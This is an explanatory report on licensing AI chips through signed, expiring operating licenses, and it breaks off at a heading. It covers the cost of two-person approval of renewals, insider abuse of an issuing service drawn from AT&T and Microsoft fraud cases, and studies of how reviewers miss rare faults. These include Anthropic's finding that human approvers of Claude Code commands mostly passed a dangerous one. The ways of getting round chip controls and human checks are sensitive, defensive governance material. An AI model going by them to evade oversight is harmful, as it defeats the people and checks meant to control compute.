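# Human approval in the automated licensing of AI chips

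## What is an operating license for an AI chip, and why can people not sign every renewal?

An operating license is a signed digital message that lets one AI chip do a set amount of work. These chips, also called AI accelerators, are the processors that data centers use to train and run large AI models. A chip that needs a license counts the work it does, stops when it reaches the license's limit, and starts again only when it receives a new license. Researchers who study how governments might regulate AI through hardware call this scheme offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents it as something governments might adopt later, if the risks from AI development warrant it or if governments have to deal with less trusted chip owners.

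Operating licenses are attractive because they can stop a stolen or smuggled chip without anyone having to find it. The issuing authority withholds new licenses, and the chip stops working when its current one runs out. A government could use the same method on chips that are where they should be if it decides in an emergency that some kind of AI development has to pause.

An export license, unlike an operating license, is a legal permit for a transaction. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a seller to have an export license to send advanced chips to any data center that provides more than a certain amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China, among other places. The export license covers the shipment and has no effect on whether the chips switch on after they arrive.

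The proposals imply that operating licenses would come from an issuing service. This is software that receives license requests, checks them and obtains a signature made with the issuing key, the private key whose signature makes a license valid to a chip. Nearly all the licenses it issued would be renewals, which are further operating licenses for chips that already had one, with nothing else changed. The number of renewals, and how much human attention each could get, depend on details of the chip.

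### A license that runs down

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, James Petrie (2024) described the simplest version he could think of. A chip maker could deliver it even to chips it had already sold, by updating their firmware, the low-level software inside a device. Petrie credits the underlying idea to two January 2024 reports, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, and the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation.

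The license in this design is a small file with three fields: a device ID that names the chip, a license ID that numbers the license, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock.) A regulator signs the file with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that the regulator signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The chip carries this public key in its firmware, which the chip maker has signed in turn, so an owner cannot swap in a key of his own. The chip then works through a loop:

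1. On starting up, or when its allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for a license it has not yet used.
2. It applies four tests. The device ID must match its own. The license ID must be higher than that of any license it has used before. The allowance must be a sensible number (a negative one fails). The signature must match the regulator's public key.
3. If a license passes, the chip records the license ID in secure memory and adds the allowance to its meter. If none passes, the chip reports that it has no license and does no computation.
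4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

Petrie chose clock cycles over finer measures of computation because every AI chip can already count them and they track time in use closely enough for regulation. The aim is to turn chips on or off, so the meter need not distinguish between kinds of workload. His example license allows 10^15 cycles, but he doesn't say how long that would last. At an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it would last about 6.8 days of continuous running, making it roughly a weekly license. At 1 GHz, it would last 11.6 days.

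If an owner could reuse a license, one signature would unlock the chip permanently. The rising license ID prevents this only as long as the owner cannot tamper with the chip's record of what it has used, and an outsider can usually write to ordinary flash memory easily. Petrie points out that signing the record does not help, since an attacker can save an old signed record and load it back later. He prefers eFuses, tiny fuses in the chip that burn once and never reset. A chip may have few to spare, however. Petrie guesses at tens or hundreds of unused bits, and suggests larger allowances to compensate.

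That guess affects how long each license must last. If each license burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years needs licenses of about 18 days, and a chip with 20 needs licenses of about 91 days. In this design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license, so each restart burns another fuse. A chip with 20 fuses that restarts once a month would use them all up in 20 months.

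Petrie offers a fallback for chips without suitable memory. The chip generates a request containing a nonce, a fresh random number that ties the license to that request, and the owner passes the request to the regulator. Because the license works for no other request, the chip doesn't need to keep a record of old licenses. Petrie writes that the regulator's key could sign requests immediately for chips the regulator has authorized in advance. He says little about what this implies, but software would have to control a key that signs immediately at any hour.

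Owners might also hoard licenses and use them to keep their chips running after a regulator has stopped issuing new ones. Petrie's remedy is attestation, a chip's signed report of its identity and state. Before granting more licenses, the regulator would ask for proof that the chip had used its earlier ones.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware check is a single point of failure, and someone with good laboratory equipment might bypass it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip with thousands of separate locks, called security blocks. Each block has under 40,000 transistors, and Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator with 80 billion transistors. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right, and prevents that operation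 when the block has no allowance. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Each block runs its own licensing loop and keeps a counter of the operations it may still perform, which starts at zero when power comes on. The block generates a 128-bit nonce with a random number generator made of a few dozen transistors, and the chip sends the nonce, probably through the owner, to whoever authorizes use. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has permanently wired into the circuit, adds the license's allowance to the counter, and subtracts one for each operation it performs.

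Chips lose their unused allowance at power-off in both designs, but they recover differently. Under the 2024 design, an owner can keep spare licenses in the chip's memory, so a restarted chip can use the next one without contacting anybody. Storing licenses doesn't help under the 2025 design, because each license is valid for only one nonce and the restarted blocks generate new nonces. Every restart therefore requires a new exchange with the authorizer, and the chip is idle until the new licenses arrive.

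The 2025 paper describes several ways to prevent license reuse, including random nonces. Since it is hard to verify that a random number generator is honest, Petrie suggests that some blocks build their nonce from a fixed block ID and a counter held in antifuses, which are bits that a circuit can write only once. Daily licenses for five years would use about 2,000 of these bits. Another variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in each block and gives a copy to the authorizer. Each nonce selects 50 of those bits, which a valid license must supply. Because every license reveals some of the secret bits, Petrie proposes monthly licenses for this variant, or about 100 in five years if the chip does not restart often. The choice of circuit can therefore determine how often a chip renews before a regulator is involved.

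The paper also contains the only published count of licenses among these sources. To show that a nonce will practically never repeat, Petrie estimates how many licenses authorizers would have signed after five years. He assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, and gives the total as 36 × 10^12. Those factors multiply to 3.65 × 10^12, about a tenth of his figure. The correction strengthens his argument about nonces, because it lowers the chance of a new nonce matching an old one from about 10^-25 to about 10^-26. The smaller total is the better basis for planning the capacity of an issuing service.

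Neither paper specifies who should make authorization decisions. Petrie (2024) says only that the regulator should probably not be the chip maker, which has its own commercial interests (he mentions the bad publicity of refusing a customer). A footnote in the 2025 paper puts these decisions out of scope but mentions domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement as candidates to make them. Both designs also leave open how an issuing service should be run from day to day and which of its actions need a human.

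### What the law requires so far

No US law requires an operating license for a chip, and the Chip Security Act, the bill closest to passing in December 2026, would not introduce one. The bill, introduced in May 2025, concerns the location of chips. An August 2025 text would have required exported chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification (House Rules Committee, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's central requirement, a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Rehman is not a lawyer, but the quoted wording is clear enough. This version counts periodic on-site audits as one such mechanism, so a chip could satisfy it without new circuitry or firmware.

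In early December 2026, Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Act had won the last approval it needed to enter the annual defense bill. The approval came from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, according to unnamed sources. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Eastland writes that the Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

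According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026), which relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster gave to MIT Technology Review, the Act would show where chips are but provide no way to disable a diverted one. Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the Act, said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licenses to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. Reuters reported in 2025 that his original plan was to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting.

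It is too early to say whether Foster's bill would create a stream of renewals, because a check before a chip connects need not be repeated. If a license lasted as long as the chip, there would be one decision per chip, and two people could reasonably make it. Infobae's account gives no license length. The bill will also meet resistance. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed even the location requirements as untested and potentially unworkable, and a licensing mandate would involve much more than location.

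### What it would take for two people to approve each renewal

Dual control requires two authorized people to each approve an action before it takes effect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists it as "dual authorization" in SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls. Both approvers must be people, and auditing licenses after they take effect does not qualify. Petrie suggested in 2024 that several regulators might each sign every license, or that two thirds of an approved group might, and in 2025 he recommended requiring a quorum of independent parties for any use of the keys. Both proposals protect against key theft, but if each party's server automatically signs whatever passes its checks, a license can get several signatures without anyone having looked at it.

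If dual control applied to every renewal in a fleet of one million chips, the number Petrie assumes in his 2025 estimate, two reviewers would have to approve each renewal. We assume each reviewer spends 30 seconds on it. Neither paper gives a review time, and 30 seconds is a low guess, enough to read an owner's name and a device ID but hardly enough to check anything. With daily licenses, the million renewals would take 60 million seconds of reviewing each day, which is about 16,700 person-hours or 2,080 eight-hour shifts. The table gives the same calculation for other license lengths. Its last column counts signatures for a chip of the 2025 type with 1,000 security blocks, each of which needs its own license.

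| License length | Renewals a day (1 million chips) | Person-hours a day | Eight-hour shifts a day | Signatures a second (1,000 blocks per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2,000,000 | 33,300 | 4,170 | 23,100 |
| 1 day | 1,000,000 | 16,700 | 2,080 | 11,600 |
| 6.8 days | 147,000 | 2,450 | 306 | 1,700 |
| 30 days | 33,300 | 556 | 69 | 386 |
| 90 days | 11,100 | 185 | 23 | 129 |

People cannot sign licenses by hand at the rates in the last column, whether 129 a second or the 23,000 a second that Petrie's two licenses per block per day imply. Software must therefore sign the licenses in any design with a separate license for every block, as it already does in services that sign code and certificates in bulk. People could conceivably still approve the licenses chip by chip before the software signs them.

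For that, the middle columns are less damning than they might look. At 220 working days a year, 2,080 shifts every day of the year come to about 3,500 reviewers, or one for every 290 chips. This would be a large and tedious office, but governments run larger ones. With 90-day licenses about 38 reviewers would do. So "people cannot approve every renewal" is false as a general statement. It depends on how long licenses last and how many chips there are, and also on how long a reviewer takes: at five minutes each instead of 30 seconds, every staffing figure grows tenfold, and even the 90-day license needs 231 shifts a day. (Whether anyone reading thousands of near-identical requests would notice the bad one is a separate matter.)

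Why not simply issue 90-day licenses, then, and hire the 38 reviewers?

One reason is that chips restart. The 90-day row assumes that every chip runs for 90 days without losing power. If a data center with 100,000 chips of the 2025 type lost power, all of its allowances would go to zero at once, and every chip would need new licenses before it could do anything. The 23 daily shifts that normally cover the million-chip fleet get through about 11,100 chips a day, so they would need nine days to clear this one site, while every other renewal waited. Software signing 23,100 licenses a second would sign all 100 million block licenses in about 72 minutes. Storing spare licenses in the chip's memory, as in the 2024 design, would avoid the queue, but it would also let an owner keep running the chips after the regulator had stopped issuing licenses.

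The other reason is that chips with long licenses take longer to shut down. If renewals are spread evenly and a government stops issuing 90-day licenses today, half the chips will still be running in 45 days and the last will stop after 90. With daily licenses, they will all stop by tomorrow. Petrie writes in the 2024 paper that the number of licenses per chip should spare owners trouble while still letting the regulator halt chips in an emergency. But Petrie recommends in 2025 that licenses stay valid for a period of days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down a legitimate data center. This suggests a license of between a few days and a few weeks, with a reviewing load in the middle of the table.

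The length of the license matters less for theft and smuggling than one might expect, because moving a chip means unplugging it, and an unplugged chip loses its allowance. A smuggled chip of the 2025 type arrives with no allowance, however recently it renewed, and has to request more. But requests go through the owner, so a dishonest owner could pass on requests from a chip that is now in another country. An issuing service that checked only the device ID would grant them, as would two reviewers who saw only that ID.

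The number of chips in use is probably larger than Petrie's million, which is a round number chosen for an argument about nonces. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest data centers then under construction would house hundreds of thousands of advanced chips each, so a handful of such sites would hold a million. The 2025 design paper also cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. The number of chips grows too, though more slowly, because each generation does more work per chip. The reviewing load grows in proportion to the number of chips. Ten million chips on weekly licenses of the length in Petrie's example would need about 3,060 shifts a day, more than one million chips on daily licenses would need.

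Each renewal is probably not a separate decision, although these calculations treat it as one, because by definition nothing has changed since the last license except that the chip has used it up. The process that Petrie sketched in 2024 already separates judgment from signing. An owner sends the regulator the device IDs of its chips, by email if necessary, and perhaps their location and intended use. The regulator verifies that the owner is entitled to use those chips, then generates licenses for all of them, so it is judging an owner and a list of chips. Most AI chips belong to large companies, Petrie notes, so there are far fewer owners to judge than chips to license. Having two people spend hours on each owner would take less total time than spending half a minute on every chip. The issuing service would keep the approved list as a chip register, which records each chip's owner, location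 and status, and would sign renewals for all the chips in it.

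## What could an insider do with the issuing service without stealing its key?

When software signs renewals for every chip in the register, the issuing key becomes an obvious target. Petrie warned in 2025 that a thief who obtained it could make unlimited valid licenses and bypass the off-switch completely. He recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores it and signs only under set conditions. He also suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, so that a stolen key would expose only one batch.

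Those measures do little against an insider who leaves the key where it is and gets the service to use it. An insider here is someone with authorized access to the issuing service who misuses that access. If an insider changes a chip's status from stolen to active, the service passes the next request for that chip to the module as usual, and the module signs it, producing a genuine license.

Petrie's papers hardly discuss this threat. The 2025 paper's list of attacks on the system around the chip covers theft or destruction of the key and loss of the network connection. The insider in the 2024 paper works for a chip maker, and an attacker might get him to put a backdoor in the firmware. We must therefore infer from how the chips work what a dishonest employee of the licensing authority could do. Two criminal cases, at AT&T and Microsoft, give some evidence of how insiders behave when software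 issues something valuable on request.

Someone who steals the key needs access only once. They can then sign licenses on their own computer for any chip and any nonce, and the issuing service will have no record of them. In the 2025 design, they could keep signing licenses for the life of the chips, because the chips' public key is permanent. In the 2024 design, a firmware update could replace the public key, but an owner profiting from the stolen key would have no reason to install it.

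An insider who doesn't have the key needs the service for every new license, because nobody can sign a license for a nonce that the chip has not yet produced. The service's software can record each of these licenses. If the insider pushes through each request himself, a smuggled chip on daily licenses stops working within a day after he loses access. He could keep it running longer by changing the service so that it continues to issue licenses without him.

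### What each part of the service would give an insider

Neither paper describes the inside of an issuing service. Such a service would need at least a way to receive requests, a chip register, an issuance policy (the machine-readable rules for granting or refusing a license), a way to test the software, and logs. The table lists the kinds of misuse each part would make possible.

| Part of the service | For a chip that the rules would refuse | Against an honest owner |
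|---|---|---|
| Request intake | Licenses for requests that skipped a check | Lost or delayed requests |
| Chip register | Continuing renewals for an unregistered or blocked chip | Refusals for chips falsely listed as stolen |
| Issuance policy | Oversized licenses, or no checks for a whole class of chips | Refusals for a whole class of chips |
| Test accounts | Working licenses outside the normal checks | Little |
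| Logs | No licenses, but more time before anyone notices the other misuse | False evidence of wrongdoing |

An insider would gain the most for the least effort by changing the register. Petrie (2025) aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If each chip has 1,000 security blocks and each block needs a daily license, an insider who relied on false requests would have to get 10 million of them through the service every day to license that many chips. He could achieve the same result by changing 10,000 register entries once. The service would then renew those chips' licenses like any others, and an auditor who compared the licenses with the register would find nothing wrong. The false step is the enrollment, when the insider adds a chip to the register or restores one that had been removed or blocked. A cap on the number of licenses would hinder false requests much more than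 false enrollments.

The issuance policy sets how much work a license allows, so an insider who changed it could issue oversized licenses. The chip would limit the damage only if it enforced its own maximum license size, and Petrie doesn't specify one for the 2024 design. At 1.7 GHz, one license for 2.7 × 10^17 cycles would run a chip for five years, provided it never lost power. If the firmware refused any license above 10^15 cycles, the size of Petrie's example license, the same five years would take 268 licenses. A chip with 100 spare fuses could use only 100 licenses, enough for about 22 months. The maximum would also limit someone who stole the key, because the chip enforces it.

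An insider could also help an owner stockpile. In the 2024 design, the insider would only have to waive the attestation that guards against hoarding. Spare licenses are useless in the 2025 design, but Petrie sets no maximum for the counter in each block, so a chip might be able to store the allowance from several licenses until it next lost power.

Refusing licenses can also do harm. One of Petrie's security goals in 2025 is that nobody should be able to exploit the security blocks to stop legitimate use of chips. If the register wrongly listed an honest owner's chips as stolen, the owner would lose the use of them when their current licenses ran out, or immediately after a power cut. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping a data center with 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. This damage is reversible, whereas Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the issuing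 key would disable the chips permanently. Wrongful refusals are also hard to hide, because the owner would complain within the hour, while someone who wrongly received a license would not report it.

Some jobs would only let an insider withhold licenses. Petrie suggested in 2024 that chip makers could distribute licenses from their existing servers after the regulator had approved and signed them. A dishonest employee at the chip maker could hold a license back but could not create or enlarge one, because the chip would reject a file that did not match its signature.

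### Which chips would need an insider's help

Because each license works on only one chip, an insider cannot take a stock of licenses and sell them to strangers. The insider needs a customer who already has chips and can either supply their device IDs or keep sending fresh nonces for as long as the chips need to run.

Many holders of smuggled chips would not need an insider, since a dishonest owner can pass on their license requests. Suppose a company in a permitted country buys 2,000 chips, registers them honestly and later ships half of them to a place where they aren't allowed. It can keep renewing the licenses for all 2,000 even if everyone at the licensing authority is honest. Only something outside the issuing service, such as an inspection or a location check, would reveal that 1,000 chips are missing.

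Petrie points out that once an inspector finds chips missing, the regulator can stop licensing them. An insider then becomes worth bribing, because he can issue licenses for chips that are ineligible. These include chips that the owner has reported stolen, chips whose owner has lost his authorization, and chips that nobody ever registered. He could also help if a government stopped licensing everyone in an emergency. Better inspections would make more smuggled chips ineligible, so they would probably make bribery more attractive. A licensing authority with no dishonest staff could still be renewing licenses for many smuggled chips whose absence inspectors have not noticed.

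### Bribed employees at AT&T

AT&T sold phones at a discount or on installment plans and locked them to its network until the customer had met the terms. Call center employees could submit unlock requests for customers who qualified. Muhammad Fahd bribed some of these employees to unlock phones that did not qualify. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, AT&T's forensic analysis found that the scheme had unlocked about 1.9 million phones and cost the company about $201.5 million in payments that customers never completed, or about $106 a phone.

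In chip-licensing terms, this was misuse of request intake. The conspirators did not need to break the phones' locks, because AT&T's own systems would unlock a phone for anyone with an employee's login.

These details come mostly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2018). They are allegations, which Fahd never contested at trial because he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Prosecutors say the scheme began by April 2012. In the first year, employees received lists of phones' identity numbers and submitted the unlock requests themselves. In the spring of 2013, AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made this harder, and Fahd turned to malware. Bribed employees installed programs that collected information about AT&T's network, and a developer used that information to write more programs, which submitted unlock requests automatically from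 servers outside the company. AT&T found the malware in October 2013, and the employees it had identified left the company.

Thirteen months later Fahd was recruiting again. The new insiders plugged routers and wireless access points into AT&T's internal network, which gave the conspirators remote access until about September 2017. The scheme lasted roughly five and a half years by the indictment's dates, but seven years according to the sentencing announcement.

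AT&T sued three former Bothell employees in 2015 over what appears to be the same malware, since the office and the month of discovery match. *AT&T Sues 3 Former Workers for Alleged Mobile Phone Unlocking Scheme* (Weiss, 2015) reports that, according to the company, its asset protection team saw a surge of unlock requests around September 26, 2013. Two employees' logins accounted for a disproportionate share, and their requests arrived milliseconds apart, much faster than anyone can type. GeekWire reported that AT&T claimed the malware had by then given outsiders access to "hundreds of thousands" of unlock codes. So the company found the scheme about 17 months after it began, and only after the conspirators had automated it.

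AT&T apparently required no second approval, since the indictment mentions none. One employee with the right login could unlock a phone that did not qualify by submitting a request. Requiring two people to approve each request would probably have slowed the scheme in 2012, when Fahd depended on individual employees to type in requests. That safeguard is less certain to have worked after April 2013, because the malware captured the logins of other AT&T employees as well as those of the conspirators. A system that only counted logins might have recorded two approvals even though no second person had reviewed the request. According to GeekWire, AT&T also believed that one of the three employees it sued had taken the job to join the scheme.

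Chip licenses expire, whereas an unlocked phone stays unlocked. When AT&T dismissed the insiders in 2013, that did not relock the phones they had already unlocked. If the unlocks had lasted only a week, those phones would have locked again soon after the company removed the malware. A chip smuggler therefore has to keep an insider in place for years or have him make a lasting change, and each month gives the authority another chance to discover either one.

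The money involved also makes chip licensing look more vulnerable to bribery than phone unlocking. Prosecutors put the bribes in the phone case at more than $1 million, or a little over 50 cents per phone. One insider received $428,500 over five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019). Assuming a smuggled AI chip is worth $20,000 if it works and almost nothing if it doesn't, 1,000 working chips are worth $20 million, and a $428,500 bribe would be about 2% of that. Petrie designed his 2025 chip to resist a secret project with a $1 billion budget. A buyer with that much money would surely consider bribing someone at the issuing service before trying to cut through thousands of security blocks.

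### Test accounts at Microsoft

Volodymyr Kvashuk was a software engineer who helped test Microsoft's online store. Judge Nguyen's opinion in *United States v. Kvashuk* (2022), which upheld his conviction on appeal, describes how engineers tested purchases on the live store, using test accounts and special card numbers that the store accepted without charging a bank. Microsoft stopped the store from shipping physical goods ordered by test accounts. But the block did not cover digital gift cards, which arrived by email as 25-character codes that anyone could redeem for store credit. The engineers also exempted their test accounts from Microsoft's security and risk checks, according to The Register's *Ex-Microsoft dev used test account to swipe $10m* (2019).

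In October 2017 Kvashuk used his own test account to order a single code, which went toward a subscription to Microsoft Office. Two weeks later he used it to order about $10,000 worth. He then switched to test accounts belonging to three colleagues and took far more. In all, he took codes with a face value of $10 million, but Microsoft canceled $1.8 million of them before anyone redeemed them, so the company lost about $8.2 million. Kvashuk sold codes for 55 to 60 cents on the dollar.

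Microsoft discovered the thefts when the stolen credit was spent. In February 2018 its fraud team noticed a suspicious spike in Xbox subscriptions bought with store credit and traced the credit to two of the colleagues' test accounts. The investigators at first thought an outsider was responsible, because the orders came from internet addresses outside the company. They suspended the two accounts on March 15. A week later they saw another spike from the third colleague's account and suspended that as well. Suspending individual accounts had evidently left the exemption open to the rest. The team traced the thefts to Kvashuk by searching for other accounts that had used the same addresses.

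The orders lasted between five and six months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Microsoft software engineer sentenced to nine years in prison* refers to seven months of illegal activity, which fits the period from November 2017 to May 2018 when Kvashuk moved the proceeds into his bank account. For much of that time, the store's records pointed to the wrong people. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kvashuk* (2022) adds that the team shared test accounts and passwords to a limited extent. An issuing service's log would have the same weakness if it recorded only which account made a request.

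The approval missing at AT&T was a second look at each request, whereas at Microsoft nobody had decided whether testers should be able to order gift cards. The testing program was never meant to involve gift cards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Microsoft Software Engineer Charged with Mail Fraud* (2019), but its designers had not expected anyone to order them, and prosecutors wrote in the complaint that "no safeguards were put in place". A tester could therefore obtain gift cards worth real money without payment, a risk check or anyone's permission.

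Chip licenses would be harder to sell than gift codes, because a license that names one chip is useless to anyone without that chip. But they would also be harder to revoke. Microsoft saw the stolen credit being spent in its own store and could cancel codes that nobody had yet redeemed. A chip checks its license by itself, possibly in a building with no internet connection. Petrie based his 2025 design on expiry because, he writes, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places. A license issued through a misused test account would keep working until its allowance ran out.

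An issuing service's engineers would need to test that a software change will not stop a million chips from renewing their licenses. The most convincing test is to send a real request through the live system, as Microsoft's engineers did. If the live issuing key signs the resulting license, the chip will accept it, even if the request came from a test account. If an engineer also exempts test accounts from the register check so that tests run without interruption, anyone who can use a test account can license chips that are not in the register.

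Petrie proposed separate keys for separate batches of chips to defend against key theft, but the idea would also help here. The licensing authority could keep some chips that accept only a test key and use that key to sign nearly all its test licenses, which every other chip would reject. For the few tests that still need the live key, the authority could use its own chips, entered in the register like anyone else's and given no exemptions. Microsoft's list of what a test account could not receive was missing one item. An issuing service could instead list the few chips that a test account may license and refuse all others.

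## Would two reviewers catch a bad renewal if they looked at each one?

If a licensing authority hired enough reviewers for two to approve every renewal, they would spend nearly all their time on legitimate requests. If 10,000 of a million chips were smuggled, they would account for one renewal request in a hundred. No authority reviews license requests yet, so nobody has measured how many bad ones reviewers would miss. The nearest evidence comes from people who search X-ray images for tumors or weapons, check each other's drug doses, or approve commands before a computer runs them.

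### Rare faults are easy to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one. They missed 16% when one picture in ten had a target, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

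*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) gave a more comforting explanation. People who seldom find anything start answering faster, and many of their misses are slips that they will correct if they get the chance. That would suggest giving reviewers an undo button. But the tendency to miss rare targets has been more persistent in harder searches, such as X-ray images of luggage, and making people wait before they answer did not eliminate it, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

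Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Cancers still made up about 1% of what the radiologists read, and they missed 30% of the added ones. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, they missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, as the researchers acknowledge, but if anything the radiologists had more reason to be careful when they believed the cases were real patients.

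Bad renewals could be much rarer than 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, examined millions of searches in which players of a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A smuggler with 1,000 chips out of a million would have 0.1% of them, which falls in the second group. The result suggests that a reviewer who regularly catches clerical errors could still overlook a kind of fraud they have rarely seen.

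A mismatch between two fields in a license request is easier to spot than a tumor in an image. But software can check for mismatches every time, so the bad requests that reached a human reviewer would mostly be the ones with less obvious faults.

### Approval fatigue

The closest match to a reviewer clicking "approve" is a user of Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

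Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 30 seconds per request, a license reviewer would review 960 requests in an eight-hour shift.

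There are reasons to discount these numbers. Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Unlike the testers, a license reviewer would have no programming task to get back to. The decline during the session probably matters more than the average, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

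### What a second reviewer adds

If each reviewer misses 30% of bad requests and the two work independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second always follows the first, both miss the same 30%, and the second reviewer catches nothing extra. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If *m* is the share that each reviewer misses, and *k* is the overlap between their misses, from 0 (they coincide only by chance) to 1 (the second misses everything the first does), then the share that gets past both is *m*² + *k*(*m* − *m*²).

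*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) estimated this overlap by asking people to find a T among Ls and showing them the same displays twice, at random points in a long series. The overlap averaged 0.20 for isolated targets and 0.30 for targets in a crowded cluster. The same person looked both times, and two people might overlap more or less. The paper also describes earlier work in which people were more likely to miss a target both times if it was faint. An insider who hides a fault on purpose is presumably making it similarly hard to see.

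The table applies the formula to three of the miss rates above.

| Misses by each reviewer | Both miss, independent | Both miss, overlap of 0.3 | Both miss, second follows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (targets in 1% of pictures) | 9% | 15% | 30% |
| 73% (items below 0.15%) | 53% | 59% | 73% |
| 86.4% (dangerous commands) | 75% | 78% | 86% |

Requiring two signatures greatly reduces the share of bad renewals that get through if each reviewer is fairly good at catching them, but not by much if each is poor. At the miss rate in the last row, cutting that share to 9% would take 17 fully independent reviewers.

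In Anthropic's figures, human testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command if the classifier had missed it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 15% of those, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it let through. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked about 60 people to search simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in noise. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets. Pairs who could not see each other's answers found 70.9%, more than the roughly 64% expected if their misses were independent. In a second experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made, and they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first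 inspectors. In the last quarter of that experiment, when the supposed partner marked nothing, they still found about as many targets as people working alone. Cymek cites an earlier study, though, in which second inspectors who were also doing other tasks checked substantially less.

The gain also appears outside the laboratory. In a screening program covering 28,636 women, two readers missed 5.2% of cancers and one reader missed 12.2%, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*. If the readers' misses had been independent, two readers would have missed only 1.5%, so the overlap was about 0.35, fairly close to the laboratory estimate. Other experiments have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes one series in which having two people search together did not help, while *Double Reading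 Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, found that double reading reduced misses when targets were rare.

All of these pairs made two real searches. When a rule requires two people to check routine work, the second search may never happen. Observers for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. The observers counted a check as independent if the second nurse worked without being led, and as primed if the first nurse shared information that might influence her, such as what the dose should be. Of the required checks, 92.5% were primed and 1.0% (36 doses) were independent.

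The required checks made no detectable difference to errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), although each took 6.4 minutes on average. Only 36 checks were independent, which were too few to show whether independent checking works. But the study shows how a two-person rule can turn into one person deciding and another agreeing, even in a hospital with excellent compliance on paper. Where the second check was optional, nurses made one for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps nurses check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a dose needs it, or perhaps the nurses who ask for a check are more careful anyway.

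### Three signers and one false screen

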